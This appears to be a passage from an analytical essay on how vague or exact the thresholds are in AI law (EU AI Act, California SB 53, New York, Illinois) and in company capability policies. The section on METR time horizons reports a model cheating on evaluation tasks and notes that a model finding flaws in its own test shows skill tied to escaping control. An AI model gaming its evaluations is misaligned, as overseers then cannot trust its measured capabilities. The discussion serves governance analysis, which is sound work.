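The inputs are much harder to settle. Someone has to decide whose preferences count in the utility function. Beckers and colleagues suggest that when a parent refuses a child ice cream, we might use the parent's view of what is good for the child. They offer no general method for choosing the default, and they think that people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain may be disagreeing about the default. The causal model also needs a list of possible actions. If a rescuer breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her out of a river, whether this counts as harm may depend on whether the model includes a rescue that leaves her arm intact.

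Both groups of researchers say these choices are up to the user, and Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage. It helps people who want to understand a dispute see exactly where they disagree. But it also means that "harmful", as these researchers define it, fails the third condition for exactness, that independent checkers should agree on the facts they feed into the procedure. Two auditors could correctly apply the same definition to the same incident and reach opposite verdicts.

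A regulator could make the predicate much more exact by fixing its inputs in advance, including the default action against which the chatbot's advice is compared. Suppose the chatbot advises the smoker with a cough to wait 60 days before seeing a doctor, and she would have waited 90 days if it had said nothing. The advice benefited her if the default is silence, but probably harmed her if the default is what a competent nurse would have said. The regulator can choose the nurse's advice as the default. If the company makes the choice, it has an incentive to choose silence.

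Fixing the inputs is a form of Carnap's explication, and some of the vagueness of "harm" remains in the choice of inputs. For example, no fact settles how much utility the lonely man loses when he stops calling his friends. The definitions also allow any outcome even slightly below the default to be a harm, so if each extra day of waiting adds a little to the smoker's risk, each day can add a little harm. A drafter who wants a predicate that applies only to seriously harmful advice still has to choose a cutoff.

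### The claim that no specification can be complete

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification of harm can ever be complete. Let $O$ be the true classification of a case as harmful or harmless, and let $I$ be the information in the specification. The entropy $H(O)$ measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about the classification of a random case before we consult the specification. The mutual information $I(O;I)$ measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that whenever the true classification is external to the specification:

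$$I(O;I) < H(O)$$

Some uncertainty about harm always remains. The proof is by contradiction. If no uncertainty remained, $I$ would completely determine $O$, but $O$ is external and so contains information that is not in $I$.

The theorem is false if "external" means only that the standard comes from outside the specification. The rules of chess come from outside a chess program, but the program can classify every move correctly as legal or illegal, which makes the two quantities equal. If "external" instead means that the specification doesn't fully determine the standard, the theorem is true, but only because it restates its assumption, and Young would need a separate argument that harm is external in this sense. Young compares specifications to maps, which can't contain everything about a territory, and concedes that the paper's assumptions about external reference "could be challenged".

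The theorem doesn't address vagueness either, because Young assumes that every case has a true classification. Harm must then have a sharp boundary, as it does on Williamson's theory. Elsewhere the paper comes closer to the real difficulty by considering that people use "harm" to mean many different things, such as physical injury, emotional distress and economic damage. Young conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment with a concept that has several meanings. But if people mean different things by the word, there may not be a single true classification for a specification to miss.

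Young also proposes the ratio $I(O;I)/H(O)$ as a measure of safety, with higher values meaning a better aligned system. The ratio can't measure safety, because mutual information doesn't depend on which label is which. A specification that classified every harmful case as safe and every safe case as harmful would get a perfect score of 1. If a quarter of all cases are harmful, a cautious specification that forbids half of all cases, including every harmful one, would score only about 0.38, although nothing it permits is harmful.

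## Numerical and descriptive thresholds in legislation

Legislators have had to regulate advanced AI without an agreed definition of harm. Their laws combine numbers that a developer can calculate with descriptions that somebody has to interpret. The most important number is training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. More compute generally makes a model more capable, and a developer can estimate the amount before training begins.

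### The presumption in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This predicate is vague. It is also relative, so an unchanged model can stop satisfying it as other models improve.

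Article 51 therefore adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. The European Commission's web page *Article 51*, which also refers readers to the EU's 2026 amendments (the Digital Omnibus), gives the same figure. According to the recital behind the article, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the threshold is expected to change as algorithms and hardware improve.

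The number is exact, but it is only evidence for the vague predicate. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, for example with benchmark results. It can't rely on its safety measures, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses risks that somebody has to manage. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, the criteria include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the data set.

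The Commission set a lower threshold to help developers work out whether a model is "general-purpose" at all. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the draft had proposed $10^{22}$. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of the small models behind the draft figure were academic projects, which the Act was not meant to cover. Here too, the description overrides the number. A model that took $10^{24}$ operations to train but can only transcribe speech exceeds the numerical threshold, but the Commission says it is not a general-purpose model.

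### One template in three states

California, New York and Illinois put numerical thresholds in their legal definitions. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained using more than $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). A "large frontier developer", which has more duties, is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws, which both take effect on 1 January 2027, as following the same template.

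In these states the number is part of the definition. A developer above the threshold can't avoid coverage by arguing that its model isn't very capable, and officials can't add a model that falls below it. The vague terms apply later, when a covered developer has to decide which risks to assess and which incidents to report.

| | EU AI Act | California, New York, Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (a presumption) | $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations (a definition) |
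| Developer's revenue | No minimum | Over $500 million for the heavier duties |
| Size of the disaster | No figure | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Words left open | "high-impact capabilities", "significant impact", "reasonably foreseeable" | "foreseeable and material", "materially contribute", "expert-level assistance", "meaningful human oversight" |

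The figures for deaths and damage come from the definition of "catastrophic risk", which has the same wording in California and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*. Both states define it as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on that scale in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

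"More than 50 people" is an exact number, like a speed limit, but applying it requires deciding what counts as one incident. The student programmers who wrote code to issue speeding tickets were divided by the same difficulty. Suppose an AI agent breaks into the computers of forty hospitals over a week, and two patients die at each. The 80 deaths are well over the limit if the break-ins count as a single incident, but if each hospital is a separate incident, none comes close.

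The legislatures also specified how severe the outcome must be, but not how likely. A developer who estimates the chance of such a disaster at one in ten thousand per year has to decide whether that risk is "material". The definition excludes information that people can already find "in a substantially similar form" outside AI models. Experts on biological weapons could easily disagree about whether information scattered across journal articles is similar enough to clear instructions.

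Even an exact deadline can depend on a vague predicate. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and that period can start when the developer learns enough to establish a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. Two lawyers may therefore disagree about when the 72 hours started.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's law in December 2025 with a memorandum that criticised its obligations as lacking "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) shows that this version set critical harm at 100 deaths or $1 billion. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety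 Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that it also required the compute to have cost over $100 million. The amendments of March 2026 replaced these figures with California's, which lowered the threshold from 100 people to 51. New York made the change to match California's law, which is a good reason for choosing a number but is unrelated to what "catastrophic" means. The amended text also relies on the phrase "foreseeable and material", so most of the added specificity is in other parts of the law.

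### Six operations per parameter per token

Developers usually estimate training compute with a simple formula, which the European Commission also gives:

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

$P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. In a network that uses every parameter for every token, processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

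Meta published the figures for its largest Llama 3.1 model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

This is nearly four times the EU's line but well under half of the line in the American states.

The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware use, calculated by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on processors with a peak of about $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, and a utilisation of roughly 40 per cent. These figures give $4.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, about 16 per cent more than the formula gives.

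The guidelines accept such differences, allowing an error of 30 per cent of the reported figure. A provider who honestly reports $8 \times 10^{24}$ may therefore have used up to $1.04 \times 10^{25}$, which is over the threshold. As with the radar gun, measurement error can leave it unclear whether the threshold was crossed, but the permitted error here is much larger and creates doubt for any report between about $7.7 \times 10^{24}$ and $1.43 \times 10^{25}$.

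A bigger discrepancy arises when a network doesn't use all of its parameters at once. DeepSeek-V3, a "mixture of experts" model that DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives $6.0 \times 10^{25}$ operations with all the parameters, six times the EU's threshold, and $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ with only the active ones, a third of the threshold. The lower figure is correct because the threshold is a number of operations, and inactive parameters don't add any. The Commission offers the formula only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters, but a reader who overlooked that word would wrongly conclude that DeepSeek-V3 exceeds the threshold.

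The definition of an operation is also imprecise. Pinsent Masons quotes it from the Act as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Read literally, this includes copying a number, which the formula does not count. It also excludes integer arithmetic, so a developer who found a way to train a large model entirely with integers could argue that it had used no floating-point operations. The American states closed that gap by counting both integer and floating-point operations.

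### Choices that carry a model across the line

Modern training involves much more than one pass through a text dataset, so regulators have to decide which computations count as training. The European Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission illustrates the rule with examples because it considers a complete list infeasible.

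If a company trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens, the formula gives $8.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is 16 per cent below the EU's threshold. The table adds other steps the company might have taken, counting two operations per parameter for each token a model generates and six for each token it is trained on.

| What else the company did | Operations added | Total |
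|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $8.4 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Had a 300-billion-parameter model write 4 trillion tokens, and put the best quarter into the training data | $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.08 \times 10^{25}$ |
| The same, but all the text it generated is publicly accessible | 0 | $8.4 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Had the new model write 2.5 trillion tokens of attempted solutions, and trained it on them | $2.0 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.04 \times 10^{25}$ |
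| Trained it to imitate a larger model that had itself taken $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train | 0 for training the larger model | $8.4 \times 10^{24}$ |

In the second row, the company must count the text it discarded, because it needed all 4 trillion tokens to find the best quarter. If it had to count only the quarter it kept, the total would be $9.0 \times 10^{24}$ and the model would stay below the threshold. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, on the grounds that it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. Taken literally, this exemption lets a company lower its count by publishing its synthetic data.

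The fourth row is a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The attempts look like private synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them seems to count, although the guidelines exempt the training of separate models that score the answers. Including reinforcement learning can greatly increase the total. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented a chart in which reinforcement learning took about as much compute as the original training. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning by name but has no rule about synthetic data or imitation.

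Training one model to imitate another is called distillation, and it can transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one. The Commission exempts a company that distils a model from counting the compute that trained the larger model. But it also treats everything a provider develops from one large training run, including by distillation, as a single model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) concludes that smaller variants remain general-purpose models if the larger ones were. On that reading, a company can't use the exemption when it distils its own model, but a rival that distils the same model through a paid service can.

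Whether a later modification has to be reported also depends on who makes it. Suppose the original company spends another $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations improving its model. The total is then $1.04 \times 10^{25}$, and the company has two weeks to notify the Commission. If a different company does the same work, it becomes the provider of the new model only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, here $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations. It has used less, so it isn't the provider, and the original company hasn't done anything new. It seems that nobody has to report the second company's model, although it is identical to the first and also over the threshold.

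### Rules and standards

Legal theorists call "drive no faster than 100 km/h" a rule and "drive safely" a standard. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes them by when someone works out what the law requires. The legislator does this for a rule before anyone acts, while a court or an official does it for a standard afterwards. A good rule takes a lot of work to write but little to apply, so rules make most sense for conduct that occurs often and in similar forms. If cases are rare and varied, working out in advance what to do about each one can waste effort.

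The EU's two thresholds fit this account fairly well. Thousands of developers may need to know whether they have a general-purpose model, and the Commission says it chose the $10^{23}$ criterion because many actors need conditions that are simple to check. Far fewer companies train the most advanced models, and they differ a lot, so the Commission can examine contested cases individually.

Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) explains how a rule can produce bad results even when everyone applies it correctly. His example is a restaurant that bans dogs because dogs annoy the customers. The rule is over-inclusive, because it excludes a quiet, well-behaved dog, and under-inclusive, because it admits people who annoy the customers more than any dog would. The owner could tell her staff to judge each dog individually, but then the ban would hardly be a rule. For Schauer, a rule has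 force only if people follow it in some cases where doing so doesn't serve its purpose.

By this test, the states' $10^{26}$ threshold is a real rule. The EU's $10^{25}$ threshold is a weaker one, because a provider whose model exceeds it may argue that the model falls outside the threshold's purpose.

Kaplow also argued that rules are over- and under-inclusive because they are simple, not because they are rules. A legislator could write a more complicated rule, with different thresholds for different kinds of training and a list of benchmark scores. It would fit its purpose better, but it would take longer to write and more work to apply, and it would probably go out of date faster.

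### What the line misses and what it catches

The Commission's examples show both kinds of error. It chose $10^{23}$ operations because training a model with one billion parameters on a lot of data takes roughly that many. But one unnamed model in its annex has 3.8 billion parameters and falls below the threshold because its training took only $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations, while another has 600 million parameters and exceeds the threshold with $1.3 \times 10^{23}$.

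The higher threshold has a more serious version of this problem. In its technical report, DeepSeek compared the base version of DeepSeek-V3 with that of the largest Llama 3.1 model and found V3 much better at mathematics and coding, although Llama had taken more than eleven times as much compute to train. The EU's threshold therefore covers the weaker model but not the stronger one. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 with further training in reasoning, and reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1 on several difficult benchmarks. By the company's figures, this further training cost about 5 per cent as much as training V3, so R1 is also far below the threshold.

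The EU's presumption is about a model's capability, which does not by itself show that the model is dangerous, and the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate continues, an ability that takes $10^{25}$ operations today will take about $1.25 \times 10^{24}$ in two years, and a fixed compute threshold will miss more and more models with that ability.

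The threshold also covers a growing number of models that are no longer remarkable. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says it is meant to capture the most advanced models, which "a handful of companies" were then developing. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these figures, had counted more than 30 models that it believed to be above $10^{25}$, too many for all of them to be among the most advanced.

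Raising the compute threshold would exclude the unremarkable models but miss more of the capable small ones, and lowering it would do the opposite. No single number can fix both problems if models with the same compute differ widely in what they can do.

These thresholds can also miss specialised models. Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025 by the Arc Institute and its collaborators, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, so its training took roughly $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Its developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data because they worried about misuse. A similar model trained with those viruses included would still fall below both high thresholds, and it wouldn't meet the Commission's general-purpose criterion either, since DNA isn't language.

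The revenue figure misses some developers too. In 2025, investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion when it had no product to sell. If such a company trained a frontier model in California, it would have to publish a basic transparency report and report critical incidents, but not write a safety framework. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

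### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that regulators need a way to identify models that need closer scrutiny, and that compute is currently the best single measure for this, though they don't claim it measures danger. Compute correlates with capability and risk, developers can calculate it before training, outsiders can in principle check it, and staying below a threshold usually means giving up some capability. It also tracks cost, so a threshold mostly spares small firms. They would use other evidence, such as capability tests, to decide which safeguards a developer needs.

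Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that training compute is a poor filter for risk because the relationship between the two is highly uncertain and changing fast. Better data, better architectures and distillation all improve a model without adding much training compute. Letting a finished model work longer on each question also improves its results, and training thresholds don't count that compute. If policymakers must use compute, she recommends a threshold that moves with the distribution of new models, combined with other measures of risk.

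Events since then partly support both of them. DeepSeek's models are the kind of case Hooker had in mind, and R1's long chains of reasoning use extra compute after training. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5, a weaker model from the same company, though it thought both were above $10^{25}$. Compute was therefore a poor way to rank OpenAI's models but still a good way to pick them out for attention, which is all that Heim and Koessler ask of it.

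How much the filter's errors matter depends on what happens to the models it catches. Catching a harmless model in California places little burden on a developer with modest revenue, which mostly has to publish facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. The burden is heavier in the EU, but the provider can contest the classification. Missing a dangerous model could be far worse. This favors a low threshold, even if it catches many harmless models, and suggests that the American states have the weaker design, because their threshold is ten times higher and they have no way to add a model below it. Their defenders could fairly reply that a company can tell whether the rules apply to it when the threshold is a number that no official can override.

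SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how complex that question is, and whether parties other than the developer can verify the answer. These criteria are close to the second and third conditions for an exact predicate, which are a workable procedure and a measurement that independent checkers can agree on. A compute threshold meets the second condition fairly well but the third less well, because outsiders usually have to guess how much compute was used to train closed models.

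### Who decides the borderline cases

In the EU, the provider makes the first estimate and the European Commission decides on the classification. A provider that expects to cross the $10^{25}$ threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can include arguments against the classification. The Commission then considers whether these "manifestly" call the presumption into question. If it intends to reject them, it must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. The extra duties apply throughout, so arguing does not delay them. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end, but it can reverse its decision if important facts change.

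The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. The provider must then wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and must give new reasons. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

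California has no comparable procedure. A developer decides for itself whether it has passed $10^{26}$ operations and whether a risk is foreseeable and material. If the Attorney General disagrees, he alone can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and a court will have to decide what the words mean. Beforehand, a developer can only ask its lawyers whether a one-in-ten-thousand risk is "material".

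New York gives an agency a larger role. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may issue regulations, which could settle some questions about counting before a dispute arises. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office, and after a hearing it can fine a company $1,000 a day for operating without one. The office will therefore have to judge, in practice, who is covered. The Attorney General can seek larger penalties in court, up to $3 million for repeated violations.

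Illinois has similar penalties and filing duties, but from 2028 it will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements for its safety framework. "Substantially" is also vague, but someone without a financial interest in the company will be applying it.

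Auditors can only compare a developer's conduct with the framework the developer has written. All three state laws require the framework to describe the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and a large developer that fails to comply with its framework can be penalized. None of the legislatures has set those thresholds, so the companies have to decide which capabilities are dangerous and how to test for them.

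## Capability thresholds in company policies and contracts

AI companies set thresholds of this kind well before any state required them. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer promises to apply stronger safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests or tighter security around the model's parameters. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three have since rewritten their policies.

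A developer can estimate training compute before it trains a model, but it has to test the finished model to learn what it can do. Someone then has to decide whether the results show that the model has the capability the policy describes.

### The wording at three companies

All three policies have a threshold for models that help people make chemical or biological weapons. The lower of the two thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers systems that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and deploy such weapons. The threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) applies to models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. The one in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) applies to models that give actors with low to medium resources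 enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

Google DeepMind's version sounds the most mathematical. Expected harm is a probability multiplied by an amount, so the extra harm from a model is roughly

$$N \times (p_1 - p_0) \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of people who would try an attack, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are their chances of success without and with the model, and $D$ is the number of deaths if one succeeds. Suppose 1,000 people would try in a given year, the model raises each one's chance from one in a million to three in a million, and a success kills a million people. The model then adds 2,000 expected deaths a year. But nobody knows $p_1 - p_0$ to within a factor of ten, so the answer could as easily be 200 or 20,000, and the threshold doesn't give a number for "severe" to compare it with.

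The thresholds for AI research vary more. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical level includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Google DeepMind's threshold is AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress.

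OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists "measurable" among the five criteria a risk must meet before the company tracks it. But a measurable risk can still have a vaguely worded threshold, and vagueness needs a different remedy from measurement error. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that a developer could run every experiment it wanted, without cost or danger. If the results would settle whether a term applies, the term is measurable, though with error. If people who had seen all the results could still reasonably disagree, the term is vague.

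### A threshold for novel biological weapons

Anthropic's higher threshold in this area, CB-2, covers new weapons. A model meets it if a well-resourced team could use the model to develop and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic revised the wording in May 2026 and added footnotes explaining several terms.

| Term | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
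| What a team could do "otherwise" (with the best AI models of 2023) | Nearly exact baseline, measurable with error | The date is fixed and the models are known, but someone has to estimate what a team could do with them |
| A team "could" do the work with the model | Measurable with error | A full trial would show it, though nobody could safely run one |
| Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse | Partly measurable, partly vague | Estimates of the death toll differ, and so do views of what is "comparable" |
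| A "well-resourced" team | Vague | The footnote mentions millions of dollars and recent PhDs, but only as an example |
| A "small number" of specialists | Vague | The footnote says "E.g., hundreds" |
| "Functionally substitute" for expertise | Vague | A model may replace some of what a specialist does but not all of it |

The footnotes narrow the range of disagreement by ruling out, for example, the reading that "a small number" means five people. But they don't set a boundary, because an example of a clear case can't be used to tell where the clear cases end. Even the comparison with COVID-19 leaves a wide range, since countries reported about seven million deaths, while the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

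Anthropic tests for CB-2 with harmless stand-ins for weapons work. In one exercise, teams used Claude Mythos 5.2, a model released in November 2026, on a project involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, was 8.4 days. Thirteen of the 16 participants said that without the model they couldn't have done the task in the 16 hours allowed. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

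The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that conclusion but complains that Anthropic didn't state what higher number would have changed it. The complaint is fair, and better tests wouldn't resolve it. Even if the graders had been exactly right about the 15 days, somebody would still have to decide whether saving a team 15 days is the same as replacing a world-leading specialist. Anthropic could set a threshold beforehand, such as two reports scoring at least 7 for feasibility. Outsiders could then check whether the threshold had been met, though people could argue about whether it was the right one.

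Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous model, Mythos 5.1, had reached the same verdict "with some uncertainty". The phrase could mean that Anthropic was unsure how much the model would help a weapons team, or how much help the threshold requires.

### When nobody can rule a threshold out

Anthropic once set numerical thresholds in advance, and the result was still doubtful. In early 2025 it gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of its models with the safeguards removed. Its analysts had concluded that the risk would be acceptable if the model raised scores by a factor of 2.8 or less, and significantly higher at a factor of 5 or more. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4, the internet group averaged 25 per cent and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, a factor of about 2.5.

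That is below the lower number, but each average had a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points. If the true averages were 38 and 50, the factor would be only 1.3, and if they were 12 and 76, it would be 6.3. These extremes are unlikely, but the trial couldn't show whether the model's true factor was above or below 2.8. It also couldn't show whether success at writing plans would carry over to a laboratory.

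In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let a model keep the lower safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 that month with the stronger set, known as AI Safety Level 3, while stating that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and operate a computer, as High capability. It did so as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

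A precautionary rule requires the developer to show that a model lacks a capability, rather than requiring proof that the model has it. This deals sensibly with measurement error, because a wide margin of error now counts against releasing the model with weak safeguards, where before it would have counted as a lack of proof. However, some harmless models get filters they don't need, and biology students have questions refused. The rule is also still vague, because "sufficiently far away" has borderline cases, and two people who agree that there is a 3 per cent chance of danger may disagree about whether that is low enough to rule danger out.

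Anthropic has moved away from numerical requirements. Its first policy required a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before a model with six times the "effective compute" could reach a threshold. In 2024 Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques, and it dropped the figure. In February 2026 it stopped promising to pause training whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) relays the company's explanation that biology tests could neither exclude a high risk nor prove one, which made it hard to use the thresholds as red lines. Competition was another reason for the change.

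On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September, it declared Astra its first model at that level. One way for a model to qualify is to find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that a program's makers don't know about) without human help "in many hardened real-world critical systems".

Whether an exploit works is a nearly exact criterion, since a tester can run it and see whether it gives her control of the machine. "Many" and "hardened" are vague, but they still have clear cases. Once a model has broken into a great number of well-defended systems, evaluators don't need to know exactly where "many" begins. More testing could therefore justify the second statement without a more precise definition. The first statement was about OpenAI's evidence and the second was about the model, so both could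 be true even if the model hadn't changed.

### One model, three time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a measure that looks much better suited to an exact threshold. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where the length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gives the model many software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve of the form

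$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of $t$ hours, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half.

In June 2026, METR published three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. The horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, about 71 hours if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. If a policy required stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, about a working week, Sol would be below the threshold on the first figure and above it on the other two.

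An invented example shows how a scoring convention can have such a large effect. Suppose a model makes 22 attempts at 40-hour tasks, succeeding honestly in 8, failing in 6 and cheating in 8. If $\beta$ is 0.5, which gives a fairly flat curve, the formula rearranges to $h = 40 \times (s/f)^2$, where $s$ is the number of successes and $f$ the number of failures.

| Cheating attempts count as | Success rate | Horizon | Above 40 hours? |
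|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 8 of 22 (36%) | 13 hours | No |
| Nothing (left out) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 71 hours | Yes |
| Successes | 16 of 22 (73%) | 284 hours | Yes |

The success rate doubles between the first row and the last, but the horizon grows more than 20-fold, because a flat curve falls to one half only far to the right.

More data wouldn't resolve this, because the definition of a time horizon doesn't cover cheating. Three analysts could agree on every fact about the same attempts and still report 13, 71 and 284 hours, just as the student programmers issued different numbers of tickets from the same speeds and limits. Whoever writes the threshold has to specify how to count attempts that involve cheating.

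The best way to score cheating depends on what the threshold is for. If it is meant to show when a model can replace a software engineer, cheating should count as failure, since an employer gets nothing useful from it. If it is meant to show when a model could escape human control, a model that finds a flaw in its own test has shown some of the skill that people are worried about. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, so a model that cheats mostly when it is stuck would get too high a score.

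Adding "attempts in which the model cheats count as failures" to the policy would make the predicate much more exact, though "cheats" would still be a little vague. If a programmer leaves the expected answers in a folder and the model reads them while looking for something else, reasonable people could disagree about whether it cheated.

### Intervals and under-elicitation

Horizon estimates depend on the choice of convention, and they also have measurement error. METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 6 to 98 hours. To calculate such an interval, METR resamples its tasks and attempts at random, with repeats, thousands of times, recalculates the horizon each time, and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results. The interval was this wide because the model succeeded at nearly all of METR's tasks, so very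 few were hard enough to show where its success rate fell to one half.

A 40-hour threshold lies inside this interval, so the policy would also need a rule for this case. A regulator could use the central estimate, which would put Opus 4.6 below the threshold, or the upper end, which would put it above. Testing on longer tasks would help by narrowing the interval. The interval covers only chance variation in tasks and attempts. It doesn't account for the effect of scoring cheating differently or the possibility that other testers would get better performance from the model.

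Testers call that last problem under-elicitation. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of five. A tester who lets it try once will usually record a failure. An attacker who lets it try ten times, and can recognise a good answer, will succeed with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89 per cent. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, including picking the best of several answers and letting the model reason step by step. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

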